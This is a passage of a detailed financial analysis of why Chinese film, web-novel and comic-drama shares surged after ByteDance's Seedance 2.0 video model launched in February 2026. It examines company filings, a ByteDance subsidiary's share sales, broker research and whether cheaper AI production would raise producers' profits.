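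Anticipation, by contrast, makes the measured effect smaller. MacKinlay notes that event studies have been less useful where investors partly expected the event, because the price already reflects some of its effect. Anyone who bought comic-drama shares in January was betting that AI production would keep getting cheaper, so the February jump can measure only how far Seedance 2.0 exceeded those expectations.

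### The holiday films and other AI launches

Finet named both Seedance 2.0 and advance ticket sales as causes of Tuesday's jump in film shares. The ticket sales gave cinema chains' shares a separate reason to rise. The holiday was nine days long, and eight films were scheduled for release.

The start of ticket sales was hardly a surprise, but a decent early total could well have helped cinema shares, because brokers had been cautious about the season. China International Capital Corporation (CICC), an investment bank, pointed out that Chinese studios had set their release dates about a month later than in 2025, and that the season would be compared with Ne Zha 2, which took about 15.5 billion yuan in its full run. Huaxin Securities thought expectations were low enough for an unexpected hit to raise them.

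Pre-sales for Chinese New Year films had passed 160 million yuan by 3 p.m. on Thursday 12 February, according to Stock News' *2026 Chinese New Year Film Pre-sales Surpass 160 Million Yuan* (2026). They had reached 100 million on Tuesday afternoon, so the next two days added only about 60 million. Cinema shares were falling by then. The same article describes a government programme to encourage spending around cinemas, with pilots in 16 urban areas. News of the programme came on 13 February, too late to explain the rise in shares on Monday or Tuesday.

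Timing also rules out most of the other AI launches as causes of the rally's first two days. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists the dates of major model releases. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, released new models on Thursday 12 February. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 followed on the 14th and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the 16th, when mainland exchanges were closed. These releases could have affected prices on Thursday, Friday or after the holiday, but they are general-purpose models for work such as coding, with no obvious connection to short dramas.

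Kuaishou released its video model Kling 3.0 days before Seedance 2.0, and it already offered part of the improvement. Media shares fell that week, though technology shares were also falling, which may have hidden any benefit from Kling. Still, it is odd that investors ignored one large improvement in AI video and then bid up the same sector by the daily limit for another. They may have reacted differently because Seedance 2.0 attracted far more public attention.

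### Comparing groups of companies

The web novel owners COL and iReader both closed limit-up on Monday, as did the games company Perfect World. Holiday films cannot explain those gains, because ticket sales matter to cinemas but hardly at all to owners of web novels. Seedance 2.0 is the only specific cause with the right timing for the novel owners' rise, and I think it set off most of their gain that day.

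The comparison does not help for Tuesday, because iReader, Wanda Film and Hengdian all rose by the 10% limit. They could have done so even if investors had wanted novel stocks much more than cinema stocks, or the reverse. Hong Kong prices are slightly better evidence. Maoyan and Damai Entertainment sell cinema tickets, so strong advance sales should have helped them directly. Maoyan gained 2.93% on Tuesday and Damai 6.12%. If the film season caused all of those gains, it raised ticket sellers' shares by perhaps 3% to 6%, well short of the 10% that mainland cinema chains gained. But different investors trade in the two markets, and cinema chains also sell popcorn and advertising, so the gap is only weak evidence that something besides ticket sales was lifting the mainland chains.

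On Wednesday iReader closed limit-up again while cinema shares began to fall. Decai also kept rising, so the difference does not clearly show how investors judged the two groups.

Ticket sales over the holiday can also be compared with the fall in film shares on 24 February. Omnijoi Media's *Announcement on the Box Office of the Films "Fast Life 3"* (2026) gives takings for two films the company was involved in. Between 17 and 23 February, the racing comedy Fast Life 3 (also known in English as Pegasus 3) took 2.926 billion yuan, 87% of the 3.361 billion that the previous film in the series made in its entire run. The animated Boonie Bears film took another 713 million.

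Omnijoi's shares fell more than 18% on the first day of trading after this success, so a flop can't explain the drop in its shares. Investors may have bought in expecting a hit and sold once it arrived, or they may have been leaving media shares regardless of how any film had done. Omnijoi also has to share the ticket money with cinemas and the film's other investors. Even with one hit, ticket sales for the season could have been disappointing overall, which could have hurt the cinema chains.

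Judging by these comparisons, Seedance 2.0 probably caused most of Monday's jump in companies that own novels, but I am much less confident about its effect on the rest of the week. The cinema chains' gain on Tuesday had at least two causes, and it is impossible to tell from closing prices how much each contributed. From Wednesday on, much of the remaining rise could have come from investors who had been unable to buy when stocks hit their daily price limits, and from others chasing stocks that hit new ones.

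### What a proper study would need

No published event study appears to cover the Seedance 2.0 launch. Borri and colleagues' study of American shares used a calendar of 65 AI releases that omits it. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) covers some of the same weeks but examines news about AI agents. Its main results exclude an event on 23 February because it overlapped with another the next day. The film season and the AI launches create the same problem here.

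The nearest Chinese example is an undergraduate thesis, Yijing Chen's *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (2026), which studied 104 announcements in which companies with A-shares reported adopting AI between February and August 2025. In a model that adjusts for the market, company size and valuation, the shares beat their expected return by an average of 4.4% from the day of the announcement to five trading days later. The median was only 0.5%, so a few large gains produced most of the average. Over 20 days, the average was 2.3% and not statistically significant in the same model, but 4.1% and significant when adjusting only for the market.

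A study of Seedance 2.0 would have the same problem with big winners, and the problem would be worse if the study started from the shares that made the news. COL and iReader, for instance, made the news because they rose. Researchers should choose companies from a list that existed before 9 February. They could start with the Securities Times' 16 comic-drama companies, then add cinemas, novel owners and data suppliers as separate groups, and some media companies with no link to AI video for comparison. They should exclude companies that published important news of their own. Yijing Chen, for example, dropped announcements within seven days of a financial report.

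The normal period would have to end before Hengdian's run began in late January. The event window should open on Monday 9 February, three days before the formal launch. It should last several days because of the daily price limits and because investors sometimes take time to recognise a model's importance. American shares reacted to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 only after the first usage figures and analyses appeared, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

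Longer windows make small effects harder to detect. MacKinlay calculates that a test on 50 shares would detect a 1% effect 94% of the time with daily returns, but only 35% of the time with weekly ones. The February gains were large enough to detect even over a longer window. Smaller moves would be harder to detect, and a fair study has to include the companies that had them.

All the companies share one event date, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of 16 shares normally deviates from its expected return by about 2% a day. If the deviations are independent, the average of the 16 deviates by only 0.5%. But concept stocks move together, and with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the average deviates by about 1.5%. MacKinlay suggests treating such a group as a single portfolio, which accounts for these shared movements.

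To account for the price limits, researchers would need the unfilled buy orders at each close, which show whether a share at 10% had a long queue of orders or barely reached the limit. They could then follow each share until it first closed away from its limit. Account records like those Chen, Gao and colleagues obtained would show how many of Monday's buyers had sold by Tuesday. Researchers could check the whole method by applying it to the release of Kling 3.0, a similar model that came out a few days earlier and was relevant to the same companies, but caused much less excitement.

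## Company filings, fund flows and shareholder sales

Account records showing who bought in February are not public, but company filings provide some information. Several companies used their abnormal-fluctuation notices to tell investors how little money they made from AI video. Large shareholders must also report what they sell, and those reports show that a ByteDance subsidiary sold 4.3 million iReader shares during the rally.

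### How much AI business the companies had

| Company | AI video business | Net profit or loss for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| iReader | At most 1% of main-business revenue | Loss of 195 million yuan (forecast) |
| Decai | 51% of a new company without orders or revenue | Profit of 51–61 million (forecast) |
| Hengdian Film | None mentioned in its notices | Profit of 159 million |
| Huanrui Century | None mentioned in its notices | Loss of 200 million (forecast) |
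| COL Group | Several hundred AI comic dramas | Loss of 671 million |

iReader published its first notice on Wednesday 11 February, after three limit-ups. The company warned of the loss but gave no figure for AI, and stated that it had no involvement in any concept popular with the market. The 1% figure came only on Thursday evening, after the fourth limit-up, as Ye reported.

Investors could therefore read it before trading opened on Friday, but the shares rose by roughly 9% or more that day. Some buyers may not have read it. The rest either cared about revenue in later years or expected to resell at a higher price.

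Decai disclosed its own position the same evening. Its link to comic dramas is Fujian Qixiang Wuxian, a company that a Decai subsidiary and a partner founded on 5 December 2025. By the end of January, the owners had paid in 3 million yuan of the company's 10 million yuan registered capital, according to Decai's notice of 13 February. Decai expected to return to profit for 2025, but Ye reports that it attributed this to better building contracts, debt collection and cost cuts.

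Decai's shares seem to have reacted worse than iReader's. They trailed the index by 20% over three sessions, beginning that Friday, the first after the disclosure. Decai would presumably have reported a two-day fall, as Hengdian did, if the two sessions after the holiday had been enough to reach the threshold, so its shares had probably started to lag on Friday. Investors may have distinguished a company with a little AI revenue from one with none. But a fifth of Decai's tradable stock had changed hands on Thursday, and the run may have been ending anyway.

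On Thursday Decai traded at 6.07 times its book value (the accounting value of its net assets), while its sector averaged 2.61. A July notice gives Decai's guarantees both in yuan and as a percentage of its net assets, which implies net assets of about 1.55 billion yuan. At 6.07 times that figure, Decai's market value on Thursday was around 9.4 billion yuan. It had risen by some 3 billion yuan since before the rally, an increase 1,000 times the AI unit's paid-in capital.

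In May 2026, Decai guaranteed 20 million yuan of credit for the unit from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, and by late July it had raised the guarantee to 50 million. A company that needs this much credit from a supplier of computing and AI models is probably producing something or preparing to. The guarantee is not evidence of sales, but it shows how quickly an accurate statement about past business can go out of date. Buying Decai in February for what the unit might become was highly speculative, and the lack of orders at that point did not show whether the bet would succeed.

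Hengdian Film gave the bluntest warning, writing in its notice of 10 February that its share price had "seriously departed" from fundamentals and might fall quickly. Its price-earnings ratio was 229.65, about 4.6 times the media sector's 49.52.

Hengdian calculated that ratio from the closing price on Friday 6 February, the day before testing of Seedance 2.0 began. The ratio was already 192.86 on 2 February, according to an earlier notice. The shares were extremely expensive before the launch, so their valuation is little guide to how much investors were paying for AI video. Hengdian made an audited profit of 159.2 million yuan in 2025, according to its dividend notice, although it had forecast a loss for the last quarter.

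Huanrui Century forecast a loss of 200 million yuan, 17% smaller than the year before. Without one-off items, the expected loss was 400 million yuan, 82% larger than the year before, according to the company's notice of 24 February. One-off gains had covered half of the underlying loss, and the company's ordinary business was getting worse.

COL Group, by contrast, had a working AI comic-drama business with hundreds of titles and billions of views, but it still earned nearly all its revenue elsewhere. In its annual report, COL put the added revenue from AI comic dramas at "tens of millions" of yuan over nine months, against total revenue of 1.657 billion yuan. That is a little over 1% of revenue if the phrase means 20 million, and between 5% and 6% if it means 90 million.

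COL could plausibly benefit from a better video model. It had already cut the cost of a minute of 3D animation by more than 75%, and its in-house production tool now uses Seedance 2.0 among other models. But the company was still unprofitable. Revenue grew 43% in 2025, while the net loss grew from 243 million to 671 million yuan. COL attributed the larger loss to heavy spending on overseas short dramas and AI. The annual report came out in April, so investors who bought shares in February didn't have these full-year figures.

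Incentives partly explain the difference in tone between COL's report and the February notices. A company whose shares have just jumped risks trouble with regulators if it promotes a fashionable theme, but almost no risk comes from sounding gloomy. Decai and Hengdian used nearly identical boilerplate about overheated sentiment and irrational speculation. COL, which was preparing to list shares in Hong Kong and wanted new investors there, described itself as an AI-driven digital entertainment platform.

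The numbers in the filings are better evidence than the wording. Statements about "popular concepts" are nearly useless. Decai discussed the market's interest in comic dramas on 13 February, but in its 26 February notice it went back to saying that it was not involved in any popular concept.

### What iReader's four limit-ups were worth

iReader's rise can be turned into yuan with the help of a shareholder report from Beijing Quantum Jump, which sold iReader shares at prices from 25.69 to 34.20 yuan between 9 and 12 February. Starting from 23.35 yuan, four daily rises of 10%, each rounded to the nearest hundredth of a yuan, give 25.69, 28.26, 31.09 and 34.20. The first and last match the seller's range exactly, so the closing price on 6 February must have been 23.35. The report also implies that iReader had about 438.9 million shares.

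Value on 6 February: 438.9 million × 23.35 = 10.25 billion yuan

Value on 12 February: 438.9 million × 34.20 = 15.01 billion yuan

Increase: 4.76 billion yuan, or 46%

If the launch changed only the value of iReader's AI short dramas, that business had to gain 4.76 billion yuan in four days, equal to 46% of the entire company's value the previous Friday. Including Friday's further rise, the gain was about 6 billion yuan.

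iReader's *2026 年第一季度报告* (2026), its first-quarter report, gives revenue of 643 million yuan for the first quarter of 2025 and 794 million for the first quarter of 2026. If revenue in the other quarters of 2025 fell between these two figures, the year's total was between 2.6 and 3.0 billion yuan, and 1% of it was 26 to 30 million. The increase in market value was therefore more than 150 times the AI revenue. Before the rally, investors had valued the whole company at three to four times its revenue.

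A multiple of 150 sounds absurd, but a business that barely exists will have a huge multiple if anyone expects it to grow. It is more useful to ask how big the business would have to become:

| | At the media sector's price-earnings ratio (49.52) | At a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit needed | 96 million yuan | 238 million |
| Revenue needed at a 10% profit margin | 0.96 billion | 2.4 billion |
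| Share of DataEye's 2026 forecast for comic dramas (24 billion) | 4% | 10% |

A company with a large stock of novels might conceivably win 4% of that market, but iReader would have to multiply its AI revenue at least thirtyfold to do so. A 10% margin is also generous for a company that lost money in 2025. The sector's ratio of almost 50 already reflects considerable expected growth. At a more ordinary ratio of 20, iReader would need a tenth of the market.

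The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that only the AI business changed in value. Ye reports that short dramas and other adaptations had become iReader's largest business in 2025. Most of them were evidently not AI productions. If AI video cut costs across that whole business, the extra 96 million yuan a year could come from savings. That is only 3% to 4% of revenue, which would be much easier to achieve than thirtyfold growth.

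iReader would benefit from lower production costs only if it could keep the savings. Every competitor can use the same model, and cheaper production may lead to more dramas competing for the same viewers. COL reported that the cost of buying traffic for short dramas abroad kept rising. A drama producer can save money on visuals and then spend it on advertising, including on ByteDance's platforms.

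iReader's existing AI revenue was far too small to matter, so buyers were betting on what the company might earn later. The filings don't rule out that the bet could pay off, but they show that buyers had almost no results from the company to base it on.

### A ByteDance subsidiary sold during the rally

Douyin Co., Ltd., a ByteDance company, owns all of Beijing Quantum Jump. ByteDance had no listed shares, so investors bought shares in other companies instead, including one that ByteDance partly owned through Beijing Quantum Jump.

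Quantum Jump acquired 45 million shares, then 11.23% of iReader, from the company's two controlling shareholders in 2020. It had been reducing the stake well before Seedance 2.0. Filings on the sales that ended in January 2025, the plan that ended that June and the plan announced in January 2026 give the following record, together with the shareholder report:

| Period | Shares sold | Share of the permitted maximum |
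|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 to 27 January 2025 | 3,464,100 | 79% |
| 21 March to 19 June 2025 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 November 2025 | 1,100,000 | – |
| 5 February to 6 May 2026 (sales up to 12 February) | 4,312,500 | 98% |

Quantum Jump's latest plan allowed it to sell up to 1% of iReader's shares over three months. It sold almost the full amount in the first four sessions after Seedance 2.0's release. It had sold nothing on 5 and 6 February, when the plan already allowed sales.

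iReader could not trade above 25.69 yuan on Monday 9 February, and that was also the lowest price Quantum Jump received in these sales. Its Monday sales must therefore have been at the limit. It also sold at Thursday's limit of 34.20 yuan. In November it had sold shares for less than 22 yuan.

Quantum Jump stopped selling when it held 4.999978% of the company, roughly 100 shares below 5%, which is one normal trading lot on the mainland. Crossing 5% triggers a public report, and many of the duties that Chinese rules impose on large shareholders, such as announcing sales in advance, apply at 5% or above. Quantum Jump therefore appears to have chosen where to stop more because of regulation than price.

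Quantum Jump chose to sell iReader shares quickly in February, but this does not establish that ByteDance considered the rally foolish. Quantum Jump habitually sold shares, and it had told iReader of this plan on 13 January, almost four weeks before the launch, giving only its "own needs" as the reason. The share price may still have influenced the timing, because Quantum Jump had reserved the right to time its sales by the price and had let an entire selling period pass in 2025 without selling. It also stated that it intended to go on selling over the next twelve months and had no plan to buy.

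ByteDance's sales of iReader shares suggest, at most, that it was not convinced Seedance 2.0 would transform iReader's profits, since a convinced holder would have had reason to wait. ByteDance kept 84% of the stake it held at the start of February, but the 1% cap would have prevented it from selling much more. The money was too little to have mattered to ByteDance. The sales raised between 111 and 147 million yuan, which is 10 to 47 million more than the same shares would have fetched at the 6 February price.

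Quantum Jump sold too few shares to determine iReader's share price. About 15% of iReader's tradable stock changed hands on Friday alone, according to the company's notice that day. If all its shares were tradable, that is about 66 million shares, some fifteen times what Quantum Jump had sold over the previous four sessions.

Investors had known of the planned share sales since January, and iReader reminded them on Wednesday. They learned of the actual sales only after Friday's close, when the exchanges had shut for the holiday. The news may have lowered the share price on 24 February but could not have affected it earlier.

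### The court-ordered sale at Huanrui

Another large seller that week, the investment firm Beijing Qingyou Qianhe, was selling under a court order. It had pledged Huanrui shares to a bank in 2017 and defaulted, and a court in Tianjin froze them in 2022. Huanrui announced on 16 January 2026 that the court would have 22.9 million shares sold, 2.3% of the company, after a wait of 15 trading days. Counting from the announcement, the wait ended on Friday 6 February, so the sale could begin on the next trading day, which happened to be the first day of the rally.

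Qingyou Qianhe sold 7 million shares in block trades on 10 and 11 February, according to Huanrui's progress notice on the enforcement, *关于公司持股 5%以上股东所持部分股份被司法强制执行暨解除质押及冻结的进展公告* (2026). In a block trade, the buyer and seller agree on a large sale outside the ordinary order book, so the trade does not directly push down the market price. Huanrui closed limit-up on 10 February, the first day of the sales.

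The sale may have mattered more once other investors heard about it. In the progress notice, published on Thursday 12 February, Huanrui disclosed that the court sale was under way and that 15.9 million shares were still to be sold. Its shares fell sharply that day. Courts had also frozen nearly all the shares owned by two related holders, which brought the frozen total to about 6% of the company.

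The extra stock is a possible cause of Huanrui's fall that has nothing to do with AI. It is unlikely to be the only cause, since Bona Film fell heavily on the same day and several cinema shares had started falling the day before. But it makes Huanrui's fall weaker evidence that investors had changed their minds about AI video.

iReader, Decai, Hengdian and Huanrui each reported that their controlling shareholders had not traded during the periods of unusual price movement covered by their notices. The first three reported the same of their directors and executives. This is limited evidence of confidence, because a controlling shareholder who decided on Monday 9 February to sell on the exchange could not have done so before the rally ended. Quantum Jump and Qingyou Qianhe both had to wait 15 trading days between announcement and sale, and a controlling shareholder would have faced a similar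 wait.

### Trading lists and money flowing into funds

Chinese exchanges publish what traders call dragon and tiger lists, which show the heaviest buyers and sellers of shares that make extreme moves. The lists normally name the five brokerage branches with the largest purchases and the five with the largest sales, but they label institutional accounts only as institutional. If the same branch appears as a big buyer one day and a big seller the next, one of its clients was probably trading for a quick profit. Chen and colleagues found that large individual investors trade this way around limit-ups. But a branch has many clients, so the buyer and the seller may be different people.

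Turnover is a rougher measure of shareholder selling. Hengdian's rose from 1.27% to 4.48% over the ten sessions to 9 February, and iReader's rose from 5.11% to 15.12% over the ten sessions to 13 February. Many holders of both stocks were selling while the price rose, as at Decai.

Reports of money "flowing into" a share are easy to misread, because every share that one investor buys, another sells. Chinese data services usually calculate these figures by sorting trades by size and by whether the buyer or the seller accepted the other's price. A large inflow therefore means that big buyers were eager enough to accept sellers' prices, which was already clear from the rising share price.

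When a fund issues new units, it has more money to invest. An index fund for film or games companies buys the shares in its index according to their weights, whether or not a company has any use for AI video. New money in such funds could help explain why studios and cinema chains rose together on 10 February. It could not explain Decai's rise, because Decai is a building decorator and would not belong in a film index.

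Trading volume in exchange-traded funds is a poor measure of these flows. The Shanghai Stock Exchange recorded 1.63 trillion yuan of fund trading in the week of the launch, but that total includes every kind of fund, even money-market funds. Most of it was also investors trading existing units with one another, which brings a fund no new cash and does not lead it to buy shares. To see whether new money reached film and games shares, one would have to compare the number of units that film and games funds had outstanding on 6 and 13 February.

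## What brokers said investors were buying, and whether the reasoning holds

Most brokers explained the February rally by arguing that AI video would make dramas cheaper to produce, so producers would make more of them, and companies that own stories or reach large audiences would profit. Some brokers also recommended suppliers of computing power and licensed material, or expected AI shares to recover after a weak spell. There were good reasons to expect lower costs, but it was much less certain that listed companies would keep the savings, because their competitors could use the same model.

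### How brokers earn money from research

Brokers earn commissions when clients trade, and fund managers often reward useful research by sending trades to the firm that wrote it. Many brokers also trade shares themselves and help companies raise money. Notes that give clients a reason to buy therefore bring in more business than notes advising them to do nothing.

*《异环》三测及字节 AI 视频模型惊艳，继续布局游戏/多模态 AI 应用* (Fang, 2026) discloses that analysts' pay at Kaiyuan Securities depends partly on client feedback and the firm's overall earnings. Huaxin Securities discloses that it may hold shares in the companies its analysts discuss and may seek banking work from them. These disclosures are standard and don't show that any particular analyst's view was biased.

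Huaxin's ratings of these companies are little help in deciding whether a share is overpriced. On 11 February, Zhu (2026), in *Seedance2.0 推动 AIGC 进入卡尔达肖夫指数*, rated all 12 companies in Huaxin's table a Buy, which at Huaxin means the share is expected to beat the index by more than 20% within a year. On 22 February, Zhu (2026), in *春晚节点重燃 AI 传媒有望承接 AI 应用新场景*, rated 22 companies, all of them a Buy. The first table used prices from 10 February and the second used prices from 13 February. Between those dates, Huace Media fell 16% and Hengdian Film fell 14%, but Zhu's profit forecasts for both stayed the same.

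Zhu's reasons changed more than the recommendations. In *从春节档到 AI 春晚 迎 2026 年新篇章关注 AIGC*, Zhu (2026) already recommended cinema chains and companies in ByteDance's supply chain on 7 February, before the exchanges had opened and investors could trade on the news of Seedance 2.0. At the time, Zhu based the recommendations on the holiday films and AI companies' sponsorship of New Year television galas.

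The reasons also differ for Perfect World. Fang recommended it the day before the rally because of a forthcoming game, Neverness to Everness, which had begun its third pre-release test on 4 February and had more than 20 million advance registrations. That game may have contributed as much as AI video to the company's 10% rise on Monday. Fang expected Perfect World to earn 1.45 yuan per share in 2026 and Zhu expected 0.59, yet both rated it a Buy.

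Broker research is better evidence of what investors heard than of what companies were worth. Fang's note was dated Sunday 8 February, so clients could have read it before the market opened on Monday. That Monday, Su and Zhou (2026) suggested four AI application shares to clients of Bank of China Securities in *Seedance2.0 或将加速漫剧行业发展*. They listed Decai, the building decorator, first, ahead of COL Group and iReader, and gave no reason for including it. Their note went to funds, insurers and the firm's own advisers. It may help explain why Decai rose by the limit four days in a row despite having no comic-drama revenue.

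### Cheaper production

Su and Zhou argue that about 90% of the clips Seedance 2.0 generates are usable, against an industry average of about 20%, so producers waste far fewer attempts. They say this cuts the cost of a 90-minute project from more than 10,000 yuan to about 2,000, which speeds up the growth of AI comic dramas and benefits the companies that make them.

The 90% is an estimate by GeekPark, a Chinese technology publication. Guotai Haitong Securities used the same estimate and the same costs, according to Stock News' *GTHT*. A separate strategy note from Bank of China Securities relied on media reports of practitioners' comments, according to Wallstreetcn's summary. The brokers' apparent agreement probably came from several of them repeating one estimate. The estimate was reasonable. In the tests that ByteDance published in April, 85% of clips generated from text followed the instruction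 well enough, so at most 85% could have passed on every count.

The costs are a bigger problem than the usable share. The strategy note starts from 1,800 yuan for a 90-minute film in which every clip works the first time:

Before: 1,800 ÷ 0.2 = 9,000 yuan

After: 1,800 ÷ 0.9 = 2,000 yuan

The 7,000 yuan saving covers only video-generation fees. In the Guosen Securities report *Seedance 2.0开启新机遇，从IP到平台、如何看AI漫剧机会*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) put the full production cost of an AI comic drama at about 800 to 1,000 yuan a minute in early 2026. That is 72,000 to 90,000 yuan for 90 minutes, so the saving is 8% to 10% of the total. Most of the rest presumably goes on labour. Having fewer failed clips also saves workers' time, which could easily be worth more than the saving on fees, but the brokers did not estimate it.

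Even the fees may be too low. They work out at 22 yuan a minute with Seedance 2.0, while the user in Asia Society's example spent 330.6 yuan on a two-minute film, or about 165 yuan a minute. That is more than seven times as much, though one film isn't enough to show that the fees are too low.

Zheshang Securities reported a much larger saving on 23 February. It said AI had cut the production costs of comic dramas by more than 70% and production time by a third, according to Wallstreetcn's summary, *AI reconstructing the content industry + overseas monetization verification* (2026). The figures came from Ocean Engine, ByteDance's advertising business, which sells advertising to drama producers and gains when there are more dramas to promote. They also cover AI tools in general, which about 60% of comic-drama producers were already using, so much of the saving came before Seedance 2.0.

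Live-action drama had more costs left to cut. The Bank of China Securities strategists thought AI could cut spending on actors, locations and camera crews by over 90%. They also cited a film professional who said a five-second effects shot used to take a senior artist almost a month, at a salary of 3,000 yuan, and now takes two minutes and costs three yuan. The salary looks low for a senior artist, so the old cost was probably higher. But producers also have to pay for scripts, editing and attracting an audience, and the model doesn't reduce those costs a thousandfold.

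### Stories and audiences

Fang called the launch a possible "singularity" for AI film and television. Cheap production would let companies make far more dramas, and each would need a story and viewers, so Fang concluded that companies with IP or platform traffic would benefit most. The note recommended China Literature and Shanghai Film, and listed COL, Huace and Huanrui Century among the other beneficiaries.

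Zhang and colleagues developed the argument about stories. They expected cheaper production to lead to adaptations of the "dormant" novels in web publishers' catalogues. They therefore proposed valuing the publishers by the present value of the cash that a steady flow of adaptations would bring in, instead of by the price-earnings ratio.

Discounting future cash is a sound way to value a company, including one whose current profit is tiny or negative. But it requires an estimate of what each adaptation will earn, which Zhang and colleagues did not provide. The estimate matters because adaptations that only break even add nothing to the value of the company that owns the novels, however many there are.

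Stories must also be scarce for their owners to charge more for them. In the same report, Zhang and colleagues list more than 60,000 novels that Douyin had opened for adaptation, 100,000 from China Literature and over 10,000 from iReader. That is about 170,000 novels, compared with Zheshang's count of some 60,900 comic dramas released on Douyin in 2025, so a producer who wants an ordinary revenge or fantasy plot has plenty to choose from.

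Viewers already know the characters in famous stories, and a competitor can't generate that familiarity with a better model. Zheshang found that over 60% of hit comic dramas in the previous six months were adaptations of popular IP. Producers may have spent more on promoting these adaptations, though, so the figure doesn't prove that the stories made them hits.

Zhang and colleagues argued that platforms such as Douyin and Kuaishou can predict what users like and direct them to suitable dramas. Popular stories then attract viewers, who make the stories more valuable. This is plausible, but the arrangement favours whichever side is harder to replace. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can usually find another novel more easily than the novel's owner can find another platform of that size.

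Huatai Securities was more selective about producers than most brokers. It expected gains for IP owners, the leading makers of video models, and companies with scarce directors and writers, according to GMT8 Press' *Huatai Securities* (2026). This is a better argument than saying every producer gains, because a competitor cannot get scarce talent or IP by subscribing to Seedance.

### Computing power, licensed material and a rebound

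Generating video takes a lot of computing, so brokers expected more video to bring more business to data centres and chipmakers. Su and Zhou suggested the chip designers Cambricon and Hygon, along with data-centre companies such as Sinnet.

Their argument that the improvement will cut producers' spending on computing by four-fifths is hard to reconcile with their prediction that it will raise computing companies' sales. If the usable share rises from 20% to 90%, a finished clip needs 1.1 attempts instead of five. Assuming each attempt takes the same amount of computing, producers must make 4.5 times as many usable clips before demand returns to its old level. That could well happen, since Zhang and colleagues report that monthly views of AI-generated comic dramas grew 181-fold during 2025.

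Zheshang pointed to Disney's agreement to license characters to OpenAI. If other developers sign similar agreements, someone will have to track who may use which character. Zheshang expected more of this work to go to Vobile, a Hong Kong-listed company that manages digital rights for Disney and others, according to Stock News' *Seedance 2.0 Ignites Multimodal AI Trend, Enabling Mass Content Production*. Vobile's shares gained 37% in the week of the launch, by Zhu's figures.

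The Disney agreement was a weak precedent for what an ordinary developer would pay for characters or training footage, because it came with an investment in OpenAI. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that OpenAI later prepared to shut down Sora, the service for which it had licensed the characters. Nothing about Seedance 2.0 suggested that ByteDance intended to pay. Disney's lawyers accused ByteDance of treating the studio's characters as "free public domain clip art", according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

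The Bank of China Securities strategists argued for a rebound in AI shares. They believed that prices already reflected most of the bad news and that sentiment had reached a low point, and they expected a run of new models around the Spring Festival to bring buyers back. This argument has little to do with content production and does not depend on how much a drama costs to make.

Media shares had been weak only briefly, though. In the three months before the launch they gained 13.6%, while the CSI 300 lost 0.8%, according to Zhu's note of 7 February. In the last week before the launch, by Fang's figures, games shares fell 8.76% and publishing shares 2.11%, but film and television shares rose 4.29%. A rebound could explain part of the rise in games companies, but it is a poor explanation for web publishers and doesn't explain the rise in film companies, whose shares were already going up.

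### More dramas for the same audience

Feng Ji, the founder of the games studio Game Science, praised Seedance 2.0 as warmly as any broker but expected a different result. He thought the cost of ordinary video would fall towards the cost of the computing needed for one more clip. He also predicted "unprecedented inflation" in content, Stock News reported, and expected it to upend how studios organise their work.

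For the title of the 11 February note, Zhu borrowed Feng's comparison to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. In Zhu's version, AI lifts content production from the first type of civilisation to the second. Zhu left out the inflation that could follow. Dramas can lose value if their number grows faster than the time and money that viewers spend on them, much as each banknote buys less when a government prints money faster than the economy grows.

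The brokers' own figures support Feng's concern. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 100-minute animated drama took 15 to 30 people three to five months before 2024, and cost 200,000 to 500,000 yuan. By early 2026, one to three people could make an AI version in one to two weeks for 80,000 to 120,000 yuan. Zhang and colleagues welcomed this because companies could test more ideas, but it also lets small teams with little money compete with listed companies.

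Small producers already had much of the market. Zheshang calculated that the 20 largest companies received 32% of comic-drama views in 2025, which leaves about two-thirds for other companies. Wallstreetcn wrongly presented this as leading companies taking the "vast majority" of traffic.

An invented example shows how lower costs can end in lower profits. A drama earns 120 and costs 100, which leaves a profit of 20. AI then cuts the cost by 70%, to 30. If revenue stays the same, the profit rises to 90. But such profits attract new producers, and if viewers' total spending stays at 120, the dramas have to share it:

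| Number of dramas | Revenue per drama | Cost per drama | Profit per drama | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before AI | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 2.4 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 48 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 3.3 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If the number of dramas rises to 2.4 times its original level, the profit on each falls back to 20. If the number triples, the profit on each falls to 10, half what it was before costs fell. A company that had tripled its own output would still earn 30 in total.

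New producers would probably keep entering after the number of dramas reached 2.4 times its level before AI, because each drama would still earn a profit of 20 on a cost of 30. That is a return of 67%, compared with 20% before AI. If producers kept entering until the return fell back to 20%, there would be 3.3 times as many dramas as before AI. Together they would cost 100 and earn a profit of 20, the same as the single drama did, so producers as a group would be no richer.

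Audience growth would help. DataEye's forecast implies that the comic-drama market will grow 43% in 2026. If viewers' spending in the example grew as much, from 120 to 171, it would take 3.4 times as many dramas before the profit on each fell back to 20.

A smaller saving would disappear much sooner. If Seedance 2.0 cuts the total cost by only 10%, roughly what the fees alone would save, each drama costs 90 and the profit rises to 30. The profit falls back to 20 once there are 9% more dramas, which could happen within months because a small team can finish a drama in two weeks. The example also treats all dramas as equal, but a few hits earn a great deal and most titles earn very little. A company that could reliably make hits would keep more of the saving than the table shows.

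### Who keeps the saving

In general, the saving goes to whoever has something the others can't do without. Ordinary producers are in a poor position, because the tool that lowers their costs also makes it easier for competitors to enter. Zheshang put the return on paid comic dramas at 1.1, with only the top five companies above 1.2. In this business, the ratio usually compares a drama's revenue with its advertising spending. If Zheshang used it that way, a producer who takes in 110 yuan has spent 100 on advertising, leaving 10 for the script, the production and any profit.

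If production gets cheaper, a producer can afford to pay more for advertising. So can everyone else who wants the same viewers, and as they bid against each other, the saving passes to the platform that sells the advertisements. ByteDance owns one such platform, Douyin, and also supplies the video model and owns a large library of novels. It was therefore better placed than any of the listed companies to profit from Seedance 2.0, but investors could not buy its shares.

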